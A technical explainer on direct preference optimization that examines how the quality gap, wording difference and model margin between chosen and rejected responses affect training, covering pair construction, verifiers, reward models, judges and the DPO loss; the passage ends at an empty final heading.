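# How the contrast between chosen and rejected responses shapes what preference learning teaches a language model

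## Preference pairs and what contrast between them means

Preference learning is a late stage in the training of large language models. It uses preference pairs, each consisting of two responses to the same prompt, one labelled better (the chosen response) and one labelled worse (the rejected response). Training makes the model favour the chosen response over the rejected one. Developers use it to make models follow instructions closely and avoid harmful answers.

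Anyone who builds preference pairs has to decide how much the two responses should differ. An excellent answer can be paired with a very bad one or with one that is almost as good. Studies disagree on which gap works best, partly because researchers use "contrast" to mean at least three different quantities. Only one of these appears in the training formula that most of these studies use.

### From imitation to comparison

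A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, based on the prompt and the text so far. The probability of a whole response is the product of its token probabilities. For example, a three-token response whose tokens have probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9 has probability 0.36. For long responses the product becomes tiny, so researchers work with its logarithm, which is the sum of the tokens' log probabilities. They write π(y | x) for the probability that a model π gives to response y after prompt x.

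The simplest way to shift these probabilities is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model to imitate example responses. Training minimizes a loss, −log π(y | x) averaged over the examples, which makes those responses more probable.

SFT contains no information about what to avoid. A good answer and a common mistake can share most of their wording, so training on the good answer can also make the mistake more likely. Good examples are also expensive, and people often find it easier to pick the better of two answers than to write a good one. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) compared SFT with training on preference pairs, using summaries of Reddit posts. Further SFT on only the chosen summaries barely improved the starting model, while training on the pairs produced summaries that beat human-written ones about 61% of the time, with GPT-4 as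 the judge.

### The DPO loss

To learn from comparisons, one needs a link between the quality of two responses and the chance that a person prefers one of them. The usual link is the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians also use to rate sports teams from their wins and losses. It supposes that each response has a hidden quality score r(x, y), and that

p(y₁ beats y₂ | x) = exp r(x, y₁) / ( exp r(x, y₁) + exp r(x, y₂) ) = σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) )

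Here σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ), which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores. Equal scores give 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%.

Before 2023, developers mostly used this model in two steps. They trained a separate reward model to estimate r, then used reinforcement learning to push the language model towards high-scoring responses. The second step also penalized the language model for drifting from a frozen copy of the starting model. This copy is called the reference model and is written π₀ here. The number β (beta) sets the size of the penalty.

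Rafailov and colleagues showed that the reward model is unnecessary. The best possible policy (the policy being the model in training) under that penalised objective has a known form:

π_opt(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

Z(x) is whatever constant makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for r gives

r(x, y) = β log( π_opt(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ) + β log Z(x)

Z(x) is impractical to compute, but it is the same for both responses to a prompt, so it cancels when one score is subtracted from the other in the Bradley–Terry formula. What remains depends only on probabilities from the two language models. Writing y⁺ for the chosen response, y⁻ for the rejected one and π for the policy, the loss of direct preference optimization (DPO) on one pair is

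loss = −log σ(m)

m = β log( π(y⁺ | x) / π₀(y⁺ | x) ) − β log( π(y⁻ | x) / π₀(y⁻ | x) )

The quantity m is the model margin. Each logarithm is a log-ratio, which measures how much more or less probable the response has become since training began. The smaller β is, the further the policy has to move from the reference model to reach the same margin. Rafailov and colleagues set β to 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summaries, while *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (Pan, Cai and colleagues, 2025) reports that values between 0.03 and 0.1 are common.

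Suppose that partway through training the chosen response has a log-ratio of +2, which means it is about 7.4 times as probable as at the start. The rejected response has a log-ratio of −3, so its probability has fallen to about a twentieth of its original value. With β at 0.1, the margin is 0.1 × 2 − 0.1 × (−3) = 0.5. The logistic function turns 0.5 into 0.62, and the loss is 0.47.

How strongly this pair still pulls on the model depends on the gradient, the rate at which the loss changes as each of the model's parameters changes:

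gradient = −β · σ(−m) · ( ∇log π(y⁺ | x) − ∇log π(y⁻ | x) )

The symbol ∇ stands for that rate of change, and a training step moves the parameters against the gradient. The part in the large brackets sets the direction of the step, toward making the chosen response more likely and the rejected one less likely. The factor σ(−m) is a weight, which for the pair above is σ(−0.5), or about 0.38. It falls to 0.12 when the margin reaches 2, and rises to 0.73 if the model has moved the wrong way and the margin is −1. DPO therefore gives the most weight to pairs that the model still gets wrong. When Rafailov and colleagues tried a cruder method without this weight, the model's summaries degenerated into repetitions of the word "when".

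### Every pair starts with the same weight

At the first step of training, the policy is identical to the reference model, so every log-ratio and every margin is zero, and every pair has a weight of σ(0) = 0.5. A pair that contrasts a correct proof with gibberish therefore has the same weight as a pair whose two answers a careful reader could hardly rank.

The formula does not include the size of the quality gap. The label only determines which response is y⁺ and which is y⁻. *Towards Self-Improvement of Diffusion Models via Group Preference Optimization* (2025), a paper on image generators, likewise criticizes DPO for treating clear wins and "noise-level differences" alike. The two texts do affect the update through the direction in the brackets, and two very different texts will usually change the parameters differently from two similar ones, but that effect comes from their wording rather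 than from how much better one response is.

The size of the gap can affect training only through disagreement among labels. If many people judge the same pair and the true difference in score is 0.5, Bradley–Terry predicts that about 62% will prefer the better response. The dataset then contains the pair in both orders, and the opposing loss terms partly offset each other, as *No Preference Left Behind* (2024) points out. The loss on those labels is lowest when the margin is exactly 0.5, so the model would recover the gap. In datasets built by scoring responses automatically, each pair usually gets one label that always favors the higher score, so the loss keeps falling as the margin grows, however small the original gap was.

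Some researchers have changed the loss to fix this. Offset DPO, which the survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) describes, subtracts from the margin an amount that grows with the difference in score, so pairs with a larger score difference need a larger margin. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) adds another variant and lists several more. In plain DPO, the developer controls the gap only by choosing which pairs go into the dataset.

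### Three things called contrast

The quality gap is the difference in quality score between the chosen and the rejected response. In *A Systematic Examination of Preference Learning through the Lens of Instruction-Following*, Kim, Goyal and colleagues (2024) used prompts with four to six requirements that code could check, such as a maximum word length, and scored each response by the share it met. For a prompt with five requirements, a response that meets all five makes a high-contrast pair with one that meets none and a low-contrast pair with one that meets four.

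Pan and colleagues also use "contrastiveness" to mean the quality gap, but they take their scores from a reward model. Their large gaps average about 3.5 points and their small ones about 1.4. Huang and Goyal (2025), in *DCRM*, used a different reward model, and their average gaps ranged from 0.01 to 0.04. A gap can therefore be called large only relative to other gaps on the same study's scale.

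Textual distance is how much the wording of two responses differs, regardless of their quality. In *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024) report that models learn better from "contrastive" pairs, meaning pairs that differ as little as possible apart from the improvement, not pairs with a large quality gap. They made these pairs by having GPT-4 Turbo lightly revise a weaker model's answers. In one example, the original answer miscounted the Paris restaurants in a table as two, and the revision corrected the count to three while keeping the answer's outline.

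Different measures of textual distance can give conflicting results. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues measured the share of tokens that two responses have in common and their edit distance, which is the number of single-character changes needed to turn one into the other. Pairs sampled from one model shared 39% of their tokens, while pairs whose responses came from other models shared 18%. But the pairs from one model were slightly further apart by edit distance, at 1,258 changes against 1,203. This may be partly because edit distance tends to grow with length.

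Huang and Goyal's data show that the quality gap in preference pairs can change while the difference in wording stays the same. For each prompt, they took one response from Google's Gemma 2 and one from a Mistral model. In one dataset, they labeled the response with the higher reward model score as the winner. In another, the Gemma response always won. Both datasets used the same pairs of texts, so the average edit distance was 542 tokens in each. The average quality gap was half as large in the second dataset, because the Gemma response had the lower score in roughly 30% of pairs.

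All four combinations of gap and distance are possible. These invented pairs answer the prompt "In one sentence, when did the Berlin Wall fall?"

| Quality gap | Textual distance | Chosen | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | Small | The Berlin Wall fell in 1989. | The Berlin Wall fell in 1998. |
| Large | Large | The Berlin Wall fell in 1989. | Historians have written a great deal about walls, and many cities once had one. |
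| Small | Small | The Berlin Wall fell in November 1989. | The Berlin Wall fell in late 1989. |
| Small | Large | The Berlin Wall fell in November 1989. | It was 1989 when crowds finally got through the barrier that had divided the city. |

In the first pair, the words before the year are identical, so their contributions to the gradient cancel and nearly all of the training signal comes from the date. In the last pair, almost every word differs, and hardly any of the differences affect quality. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues call this a credit assignment problem. The label marks one response as better but doesn't identify which of the many differences made it so. A model might learn to be more precise about dates or to avoid opening with "It was".

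The model margin, m in the formulas above, depends on both the model and the pair. It is zero for all four pairs before training and changes at every step. Huang and Goyal use "reward margin" for the quality gap, while *No Preference Left Behind* uses the same phrase for the model margin.

A positive margin also doesn't guarantee that the chosen response is more probable than the rejected one, or that training has made it more probable. Suppose the reference model gives the chosen response a log-probability of −60 and the rejected one −50. After the changes in the worked example, these become −58 and −53. The margin is 0.5, but the rejected response is still about 150 times more probable than the chosen one. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) proves how low the loss must go before the chosen response becomes the more probable one. For this pair, the loss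 must fall below 0.31, but it is still 0.47. Log-ratios of −1 and −6 would give the same margin, even though the chosen response would then be less probable than it was before training.

### The benchmarks

In most experiments on contrast, researchers train several copies of a model, each on a different set of pairs, and then compare the copies on standard tests. Three of these tests appear in more than one experiment.

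IFEval checks whether a model follows instructions exactly. Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*, wrote 541 prompts containing 25 types of instruction that a program can verify, such as "write in more than 400 words" or a ban on commas. The checks don't measure quality or accuracy, so a dull or mistaken essay can still meet a length requirement. The test yields four scores. Prompt-level accuracy counts a prompt as passed only if the response follows every instruction in it, while instruction-level accuracy counts each instruction separately. Both have a strict version and a loose one, which disregards things like stray bold type or an opening "Sure, here it is". The loose version can also pass responses that failed, for instance when deleting the first line brings an overlong answer under its word limit.

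Researchers still use IFEval, although *MM-IFEval-Pro* (2026) lists several later benchmarks with more varied and complex constraints. Researchers don't all report IFEval results the same way. *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026) averages IFEval's four scores, while Kim and colleagues sample 16 responses per prompt and report both the share of responses that meet every constraint and the average share of constraints met.

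AlpacaEval 2 tests open-ended answers to 805 instructions of the kind people type into a chatbot. GPT-4 Turbo compares each of the tested model's answers with a baseline answer, also from GPT-4 Turbo, and the score is the tested model's win rate. The judge strongly favors longer answers. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) reports that the baseline model's own score was 22.9% when it was asked to be brief and 64.3% when it was asked to be detailed. To correct for this, the paper fits a regression that predicts the judge's verdict from the model's identity, the difference in length and the difficulty of the instruction, then sets the length term to zero and recomputes the win rate. With this correction, the same prompts moved the score only between 41.9% and 51.6%. Preference training often makes answers longer, so the corrected win rate is safer to rely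 on.

Arena-Hard uses harder questions. Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, started with 200,000 questions that users had put to Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between anonymous models. They kept 500 that called for specific knowledge or problem-solving. A judge model drafts its own solution, then rates the tested model's answer against one from an early GPT-4 on a five-point scale. It rates each pair twice, with the order swapped, because judges can favour whichever answer comes first. A Bradley–Terry fit turns the ratings into a win rate.

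Win rates from different papers are hard to compare because the papers can use different judges. Huang and Goyal, for example, ran both AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard with the cheaper GPT-4o mini as judge. A difference between two models in the same paper is much better evidence than a difference between models in separate papers.

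## How pairs are built and scored

Developers build preference pairs automatically by having a model write several responses to each prompt, scoring the responses, and pairing a higher-scoring one with a lower-scoring one. How the model generates the responses affects which quality gaps are common. The accuracy of the scores determines how many pairs have the right label.

Two methods take both responses from the policy. Rejection sampling generates complete responses independently, while Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) generates responses that branch from a shared opening. Some researchers instead revise one response to make the other, or pair the outputs of a larger and a smaller model.

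### Rejection sampling

Kim and colleagues used rejection sampling on prompts with several checkable constraints. One prompt asks for a graduation speech that capitalizes its vowels, has seven words in bold, starts its sixth sentence with "today", contains exactly three exclamation marks and ends with a one-sentence summary. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the model they later trained on the pairs, wrote 64 responses to each prompt. The team sampled at temperature 1.0, so the model picked each token with the probability it had assigned to it.

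Code first scored each response by the share of constraints it met. Kim and colleagues then set a target score for each side of a pair, such as five constraints met for the chosen response and one for the rejected response. A response had to hit its target exactly to enter a pair, and no response could appear in more than one pair.

The choice of targets has a large effect on how many pairs each prompt yields. Suppose a prompt has five constraints and the model meets each one with probability 0.6, independently of the others. The probability that a response meets exactly j of them is

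P(j) = C(5, j) · 0.6ʲ · 0.4⁵⁻ʲ

where C(5, j) is the number of ways to choose j constraints out of five. Multiplying by 64 gives the expected number of responses with each score.

| Constraints met | Probability | Expected number in 64 responses |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7.8% | 5.0 |
| 4 | 25.9% | 16.6 |
| 3 | 34.6% | 22.1 |
| 2 | 23.0% | 14.7 |
| 1 | 7.7% | 4.9 |
| 0 | 1.0% | 0.7 |

Many responses meet four of the five constraints, so each of the five perfect responses can be paired with one, which gives about five low-contrast pairs per prompt. Pairing perfect responses with those that meet only one constraint gives about four pairs on average, because either kind can run short. Pairs with the largest gap, between a perfect response and one that fails every constraint, are much rarer. About half of all prompts produce no such failing response, so they yield none of these pairs. A thousand prompts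 would yield roughly 5,000 pairs with the smallest gap but only about 650 with the largest.

If responses could appear in several pairs, five perfect responses and 17 near-perfect ones would make 85 pairs. But those pairs would contain only five different chosen responses, each repeated 17 times.

Large gaps become harder to find as models improve. If a model met each constraint with probability 0.8, about 21 of its 64 responses to a prompt would meet all five constraints, but only about one prompt in 50 would produce a response that met none. Before training, Llama 3.1 8B met all five constraints in 14% of its responses to Kim and colleagues' five-constraint test prompts. That corresponds to a probability of about 0.68 per constraint, if all constraints were independent and equally hard.

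A model that almost never capitalizes every vowel correctly will write almost no perfect responses to prompts that require it, even if it meets every other constraint. A pair in which the chosen response meets all five constraints and the rejected response meets none can come only from a prompt on which the same model sometimes succeeds completely and sometimes fails completely. Kim and colleagues kept the number of pairs and the number of distinct prompts equal across the datasets they compared, but the prompts themselves may not be the same, so datasets with different gaps may also differ somewhat in what their prompts require.

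Many researchers skip the target scores and pair the best response with the worst. *WildReward* (2026), which trains a reward model on feedback from real chatbot users, does this with four responses per prompt in one experiment and eight in another. The gap between best and worst grows with the number of responses. With the probabilities in the table, it averages 2.2 constraints for four responses, 3.0 for eight, and 4.5 for 64. Two studies that both pair best with worst can therefore use pairs with quite different levels of contrast.

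When the score is simply right or wrong, every pair has the same measured gap, and the main problem is finding prompts that produce both right and wrong responses. *Q-Reflector* (2026) trains a model to assess actions in graphical interfaces from images taken before and after each action. The model wrote five responses for each of 880 inputs, and the researchers paired responses that reached the right verdict with ones that didn't, using at most two rejected responses per input. This produced 559 pairs, so at least 321 inputs gave none, most likely because all the usable responses agreed or because the correct label was in dispute. The paper also notes that a response with the right verdict can still contain a wrong explanation.

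### Monte Carlo tree search

Tree search looks for good and bad continuations of the same partial response. Kim and colleagues adapted a version that Xie, Goyal and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Monte Carlo Tree Search Boosts Reasoning via Iterative Preference Learning*. Xie's team took inspiration from AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that mastered chess and Go by combining a neural network with tree search.

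In Kim and colleagues' version, each node of the tree is a partial response, and the root is the prompt alone. An action moves from one node to the next by adding a short sequence of tokens to the response. The tree is at most five actions deep. The search repeats three steps.

The first step is selection, which decides where in the tree to work next. From the current node s, the search moves to the action a with the highest value of

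Q(s, a) + c · P(a | s) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a))

This is the PUCT formula, short for "predictor plus upper confidence bounds applied to trees". Q(s, a) is the average quality so far after taking action a. N(s) is the number of times the search has visited the current node, and N(s, a) is the number of times it has taken action a from there. P(a | s) measures how likely the action is under the model, calculated from the average log-probability of the action's tokens. The constant c, which Kim and colleagues set to 1.0, controls how much the search explores.

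Suppose the search has visited a node nine times. Action A has a Q of 0.7, a P of 0.5 and six visits, so its total is 0.7 + 0.5 × 3/7 = 0.91. Action B has a lower Q of 0.6 and a P of 0.4, but only one visit, so its total is 0.6 + 0.4 × 3/2 = 1.20. The search picks B, because one visit isn't enough to conclude that B is worse. If B's Q stays at 0.6, two more visits bring its total down to 0.93, just below A's 0.94, and the search goes back to A.

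The second step is expansion. The model writes four new actions from the selected node, then completes the response four times from each one. These completions are called rollouts. The verifier scores each rollout by the share of constraints it meets, and the new node gets the reward

R = 0.8 × (average verifier score of its rollouts) + 0.2 × (self-evaluation)

Code can't check whether a partial response fits the requested topic, characters and tone, so the model evaluates this itself by answering yes or no. The self-evaluation score is (1 + P(yes) − P(no)) / 2, averaged over several attempts. The reward gives the rollouts' average score a weight of 0.8 and the self-evaluation score a weight of 0.2. For example, if four rollouts meet 3, 4, 4 and 5 of the 5 constraints, their average score is 0.8. With a self-evaluation score of 0.9, the reward is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.82.

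The third step, backpropagation, carries this reward back up the tree. (The term means something different in neural network training.) The Q of each action on the path becomes an average, weighted by visits, of the reward at the node it leads to and the Q values of that node's children. Say the node with reward 0.82 has two children, one with a Q of 0.9 and two visits, the other with a Q of 0.5 and one visit. The action leading to that node then has a Q of (2 × 0.9 + 1 × 0.5 + 0.82) / 4 = 0.78. After several rounds, the search moves its starting point one level down and continues until the response is complete.

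To make pairs, Kim and colleagues took a finished rollout from each of two sibling nodes, which have the same parent, and kept the pair if the two scores matched the targets for chosen and rejected responses. They used only the verifier's scores, leaving out the self-evaluation, so that a gap of three constraints meant the same thing as under rejection sampling. The two responses are identical up to the parent node and differ afterwards, so siblings directly below the root have no words in common except by chance.

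Xie and colleagues, working on math and commonsense questions, paired single reasoning steps of up to 64 tokens rather than complete responses. At each depth of the search tree, they took the candidate step with the highest Q, an estimate of how well the step will turn out, as chosen and the one with the lowest Q as rejected. The gap in each pair is the difference between these two estimates, and its size depends on what the search found.

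### Pair supply and computing costs

Kim and colleagues took prompts with five constraints and counted how many pairs with a perfect chosen response each method produced. Rejection sampling produced more high-contrast pairs, while tree search produced more low-contrast pairs and a large number of pairs overall.

The shared prefix probably explains much of this, because it settles some constraints before the responses diverge and leaves fewer for them to differ on. If a prompt requires a particular opening sentence and the prefix contains it, both responses meet that constraint, so the rejected one can't score zero. If the prefix contains a forbidden long word, neither response can be perfect. PUCT also steers the search towards promising branches, so very bad responses should become rarer as the search goes on.

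Training on everything each method produced would therefore mix up two differences, because the tree-search dataset would have both more shared prefixes and smaller gaps. Kim and colleagues separated the two by using fixed target scores to compare the methods at equal gaps, where tree search had a small advantage.

Tree search usually takes more compute than rejection sampling. In Kim and colleagues' setup, one expansion takes 4 × 4 = 16 rollouts, so four expansions need as many completed responses as all of rejection sampling, although each rollout is shorter because it starts partway through a response. The model also has to generate the self-evaluations. Independent responses can be generated in parallel on many chips, whereas each round of a search must wait for the previous round's scores. Kim and colleagues describe tree search as slower and more compute-intensive but don't report the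 number of search rounds, so the exact difference in compute is unclear.

Xie and colleagues' search took about two minutes per math problem, and one pass through 24,000 problems needed about 30 days of computing on an Nvidia A100 chip, but performance stopped improving after about 30% of the problems.

They also tested whether the search was worth its cost, by training on pairs of independently sampled responses with a comparable computing budget. The results were mixed:

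| Test | Step pairs from tree search | Pairs of independent responses |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade-school math) | 80.7% | 79.7% |
| MATH (competition math) | 32.2% | 32.9% |
| CommonsenseQA | 74.8% | 63.1% |

The advantage was large on one test, but the two math results are within a point of each other.

A more efficient search can even use fewer tokens than rejection sampling for some purposes. *FastMCTS* (2025) compared the two on 300 American and 1,000 Chinese competition or high-school math problems. For the same number of generated tokens, its search found over 30% more correct solutions. Reusing a prefix saves the tokens needed to write it again. The comparison counted correct solutions, but a preference pair also needs a suitable incorrect one.

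Generating more independent responses has limits too. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, the benefit of extra responses leveled off at around 32 per prompt.

### Verifiers

A verifier is the most exact scorer, but it can only check requirements that code can test, such as a word count, the final answer to a math problem or a program's output.

Verifiers also make mistakes. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, surveyed 58 studies of verifier errors in a related kind of training. Code that compares a final answer with a reference mostly errs by rejecting correct answers. In one of the studies, at least 99% of the math answers this kind of code accepted were correct, but it rejected 7% to 14% of correct answers on average. On general science questions, it rejected 42% to 65% of correct answers.

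*TinyV* (2025) found that 38.5% of 226,000 responses that a rule-based math checker had marked wrong were correct, according to two language models that both had to agree. The most common cause was a difference in language, for example when the reference answer contained ordinary words.

This kind of error creates false contrast. Suppose a developer pairs accepted answers with randomly selected rejected ones, and the rejected pool has the same error rate as in *TinyV*. Nearly two in five pairs would then contain two correct answers. These pairs would have the largest possible measured gap despite no real difference in correctness, and training would make a correct answer less likely because of its format.

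Tests for computer programs tend to err in the opposite direction, because a wrong program can pass a small set of tests. Gupta and Joshi report that the original tests for MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, accepted 15.3% of the programs that a larger set of tests rejected. On inspection, about half of those programs were wrong. A faulty program can therefore end up as the chosen response.

### Reward models and judges

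Reward models and judges can score any text, including essays and advice that code can't check. A reward model gives each response a number, while a judge follows written instructions, for example to pick the better of two responses or to rate one on a scale.

A reward model's accuracy depends heavily on what distinguishes the two responses. *WildReward* compares ten reward models on RM-Bench, a test with easy, normal and hard pairs. In the hard pairs, style and length can mislead the reward model about which response is correct. One strong model, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, picked the right response in 88.9% of easy pairs, 71.9% of normal ones and 42.1% of hard ones, where random guessing would get 50%. The larger of the two WildReward models had the best score on hard pairs, 69.7%.

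The size of a reward model's score gap can also be misleading. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) trained reward models after swapping a share of the chosen and rejected labels in their training data. With 10% of labels swapped, accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points, which a developer could easily overlook. The average score gap shrank much faster. Swapping about 16% of the labels halved it for one model, and swapping about 33% halved it for another. Two reward models can therefore rank responses almost equally well but differ in the size of their score gaps.

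The order of the answers can also change a judge's verdict, so Arena-Hard's judge rates each pair in both orders. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) tested three judges on 1,120 pairs of answers, showing them each pair in both orders. A consistent judge would prefer the same answer both times. Llama 3 8B was inconsistent on 76.2% of pairs, Qwen3 4B on 44.4% and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite on 25.3%. The paper also recommends judging each pair in both orders, which doubles the number of judgments.

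Larger models often do better. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) measured how far each judge's rate of choosing the first answer was from 50%. Qwen3 8B was off by 19.2 percentage points and Gemini 2.5 Pro by 0.2. This measure is more lenient than the previous one, because a judge that favors the first answer on some pairs and the second on equally many still averages 50%.

Rating one response at a time avoids the problem of answer order, but *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) found that judges' scores are also affected by the order in which the instructions list the possible scores. Even if the average score barely changes, a different response can get the top score, which makes it the chosen response in best-against-worst pairing.

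For tasks with a definite answer, a language model judge can be much less accurate than code. In their survey, Gupta and Joshi cite a comparison on 500 competition math problems. A rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, while a language model rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. They conclude that model-based verifiers tend to accept too many wrong answers, with some exceptions.

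The policy can also act as its own judge, as in both tree searches above. Xie and colleagues used AUC, the probability that a correct response scores higher than an incorrect one, to measure how well their model evaluated its own work. On the MATH problems, the AUC was 48.1% without a reference solution, no better than chance, and 76.6% with one. Reference solutions also raised the accuracy of the search's preference labels from 81.2% to 97.9%.

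### Wrong labels at small and large gaps

When a scorer makes random errors, pairs with small measured gaps are the most likely to be mislabeled. Suppose the true quality of a model's responses to a prompt is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 point, and the scorer adds a normally distributed random error to each score, also with a standard deviation of 1 point. Half of the variance in the measured scores is then error, so the best estimate of the true gap between two responses is half the measured gap. The true gap varies around that estimate with a standard deviation of 1 point.

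If the measured gap between two responses is 0.5 points, the best estimate of the true gap is 0.25. There is a 40% chance that the true gap is below zero, meaning that the response labeled as chosen is worse. If the measured gap is 3 points, the best estimate is 1.5 and the chance of a wrong label falls to 7%. Even when the label is correct, the true gap is usually smaller than the measured one.

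Real scorers show the same pattern. When *WildReward* dropped pairs from the normal set of RM-Bench whose scores differed by less than 0.2 on its four-level scale, about half the pairs remained, and accuracy on them was 87%. Accuracy on the full set was 77% to 78%, so accuracy on the dropped pairs must have been below about 70%. *CAMEL* (2026) reports a similar result for a judge that chooses between two responses. It measures the judge's confidence by how much more probable one verdict is than the other, and the errors are concentrated among the least confident verdicts.

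A low-contrast dataset built with a noisy scorer will therefore contain more wrong labels than a high-contrast one, so a worse result could come from the labels rather than the small gap. Verifiers that check simple constraints largely avoid this problem, so experiments that use them are easier to interpret. The calculation above assumes random errors. A scorer that consistently prefers long answers will give some pairs a large gap and a wrong label, and requiring a minimum gap won't remove those pairs.

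In tree search, the error comes partly from too little searching. In *Towards Stepwise Domain Knowledge-Driven Reasoning Optimization and Reflection Improvement*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained models on legal exam questions with pairs from search trees. They required a minimum difference in Q between the chosen and rejected steps, because close values may only mean that the search hasn't explored enough to tell the steps apart. They also discarded nodes the search had never visited.

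Xie and colleagues kept such pairs but trained on them less firmly. They treated each label as having a probability α of being wrong and used the loss

loss = −(1 − α) · log σ(m) − α · log σ(−m)

α = N⁻ / (N⁺ + N⁻)

where m is the model margin, and N⁺ and N⁻ are the numbers of times the search visited the chosen and the rejected step. If it visited the chosen step four times and the rejected step once, α is 0.2. Unlike the plain DPO loss, this one has a minimum at a finite margin, log(N⁺ / N⁻), which is about 1.4 in this example. With equal visits, the best margin is zero and the pair teaches no preference at all. The search thus supplies a target for the margin, although the target depends on visits and not directly on the difference in quality.

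Even a perfect verifier leaves some noise in the labels when it scores responses by how many constraints they meet. Huang, Lin and colleagues (2025) point out in *Reverse Preference Optimization for Complex Instruction Following* that the chosen response can fail a constraint that the rejected one meets. The label is then right overall but wrong about that constraint. Suppose the chosen response meets four of five equally hard constraints and the rejected one meets three. There is a 60% chance that the rejected response meets the constraint the chosen one fails. If the rejected response meets only one constraint, the chance drops to 20%. If the chosen response meets all five, this can't happen, however many the rejected one meets.

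## Theory: what a preference loss learns from the gap

Pan and colleagues worked out which policy DPO would reach with unlimited data and training, and concluded that the quality of the chosen responses matters more than the gap in quality between chosen and rejected responses. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, proved for a much simpler model that the gap can be enough to improve it, even if the chosen responses come from a weaker model than the one being trained. Much of the apparent disagreement comes from the proofs' different assumptions.

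### The ratio formula

If the data contain a pair of responses, A and B, in both orders, the best model margin is the logarithm of the odds, meaning the number of times A beats B divided by the number of times B beats A. *Preference Optimization by Estimating the Ratio of the Data Distribution* (2025) gives the result in terms of probabilities:

π(A) / π(B) = π₀(A) / π₀(B) × (odds of A over B)^(1/β)

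Pan and colleagues assume that the chosen and the rejected response to a prompt are independent draws from two distributions, written p⁺ and p⁻ here. A pair with A chosen and B rejected then has probability p⁺(A) · p⁻(B), and the reverse pair has probability p⁺(B) · p⁻(A). Dividing one by the other gives the odds, which split into a factor for A and a factor for B. A single policy can therefore match the odds of every pair at once:

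π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · ( p⁺(y | x) / p⁻(y | x) )^(1/β)

The sign ∝ means "proportional to". To get the policy, one computes the right-hand side for every response and divides by the total.

Pan and colleagues also show that reinforcement learning with the usual penalty would reach the same policy if the reward were log(p⁺ / p⁻). This reward measures how much more likely a response is among the chosen responses than among the rejected ones. Quality affects the reward only to the extent that better responses are more common among the chosen ones.

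Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C, with quality scores of 2, 1 and 0. The reference model gives each a probability of one third. Two datasets have average quality gaps of 1.0 and 0.3.

| Dataset | Response | Chosen | Rejected | Ratio | Policy at β = 1 | Policy at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large gap | A | 0.60 | 0.10 | 6.00 | 0.84 | over 0.999 |
| | B | 0.30 | 0.30 | 1.00 | 0.14 | under 0.001 |
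| | C | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.17 | 0.02 | under 0.001 |
| Small gap | A | 0.40 | 0.25 | 1.60 | 0.50 | 0.99 |
| | B | 0.35 | 0.35 | 1.00 | 0.31 | 0.01 |
| | C | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.63 | 0.19 | under 0.001 |

At β = 1, the model learns much more from the large gap. At β = 0.1, a common setting, the formula raises each ratio to the tenth power. A ratio of 1.6 becomes 110, and the best response gets 99% of the probability even with the small gap. At a β of about 0.26, the small-gap data produce the same policy as the large-gap data do at β = 1. In this ideal limit, the model can learn as much from a small gap as from a large one, as long as the two distributions differ.

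### Why small gaps still cost something

If small gaps do worse in practice, the formula points to limited data, labeling errors and short training as the likely causes.

A beats C 36 times for every time C beats A in the large-gap dataset, but only 2.56 times in the small-gap dataset. If a dataset contains five pairs of A and C, the chance that C wins most of them is about 0.02% with the large gap and 14% with the small one. A low β magnifies these chance reversals. If C wins three of the five, the observed odds are 1.5 to 1 in its favor, and at β = 0.1 the formula makes C 58 times as probable as A.

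Real datasets are further from the ideal because nearly every text appears in them only once. The observed odds are then infinite, and so is the margin that minimizes the loss. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) gives the example of a single pair, where a policy already minimizes the loss if it gives the chosen response a probability of 0.1 and the rejected one 0. The remaining 0.9 can go to any other responses, good or bad.

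Exact score targets cause the same problem however much data there is. In Kim and colleagues' datasets, a response that meets all five constraints can only be chosen, and one that meets fewer can only be rejected, so no response appears as both. The ratio is therefore infinite for every chosen response, whether the rejected ones meet four constraints or none, so the formula doesn't predict that a gap of five constraints teaches more than a gap of one.

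Preference learning should need less data if it uses the size of the rating gap between the chosen and rejected responses. *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (Viano, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents algorithms that do this and proves that they can learn at a faster statistical rate than DPO if the ratings are accurate.

Random labeling errors also increase the amount of data needed. If a labeler swaps 20% of the labels at random, the odds of A over C in the small-gap data fall from 2.56 to 1.7. The odds still favor A, so a large enough dataset would recover the right order.

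Training time matters because every pair starts with a weight of 0.5. At the first step, the average push on a response is proportional to p⁺ − p⁻, which for A is 0.5 in the large-gap data and 0.15 in the small-gap data. After a short run, the model trained on the large-gap data will put much more probability on A than the other model, even if both would eventually put nearly all their probability there.

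### What the formula assumes

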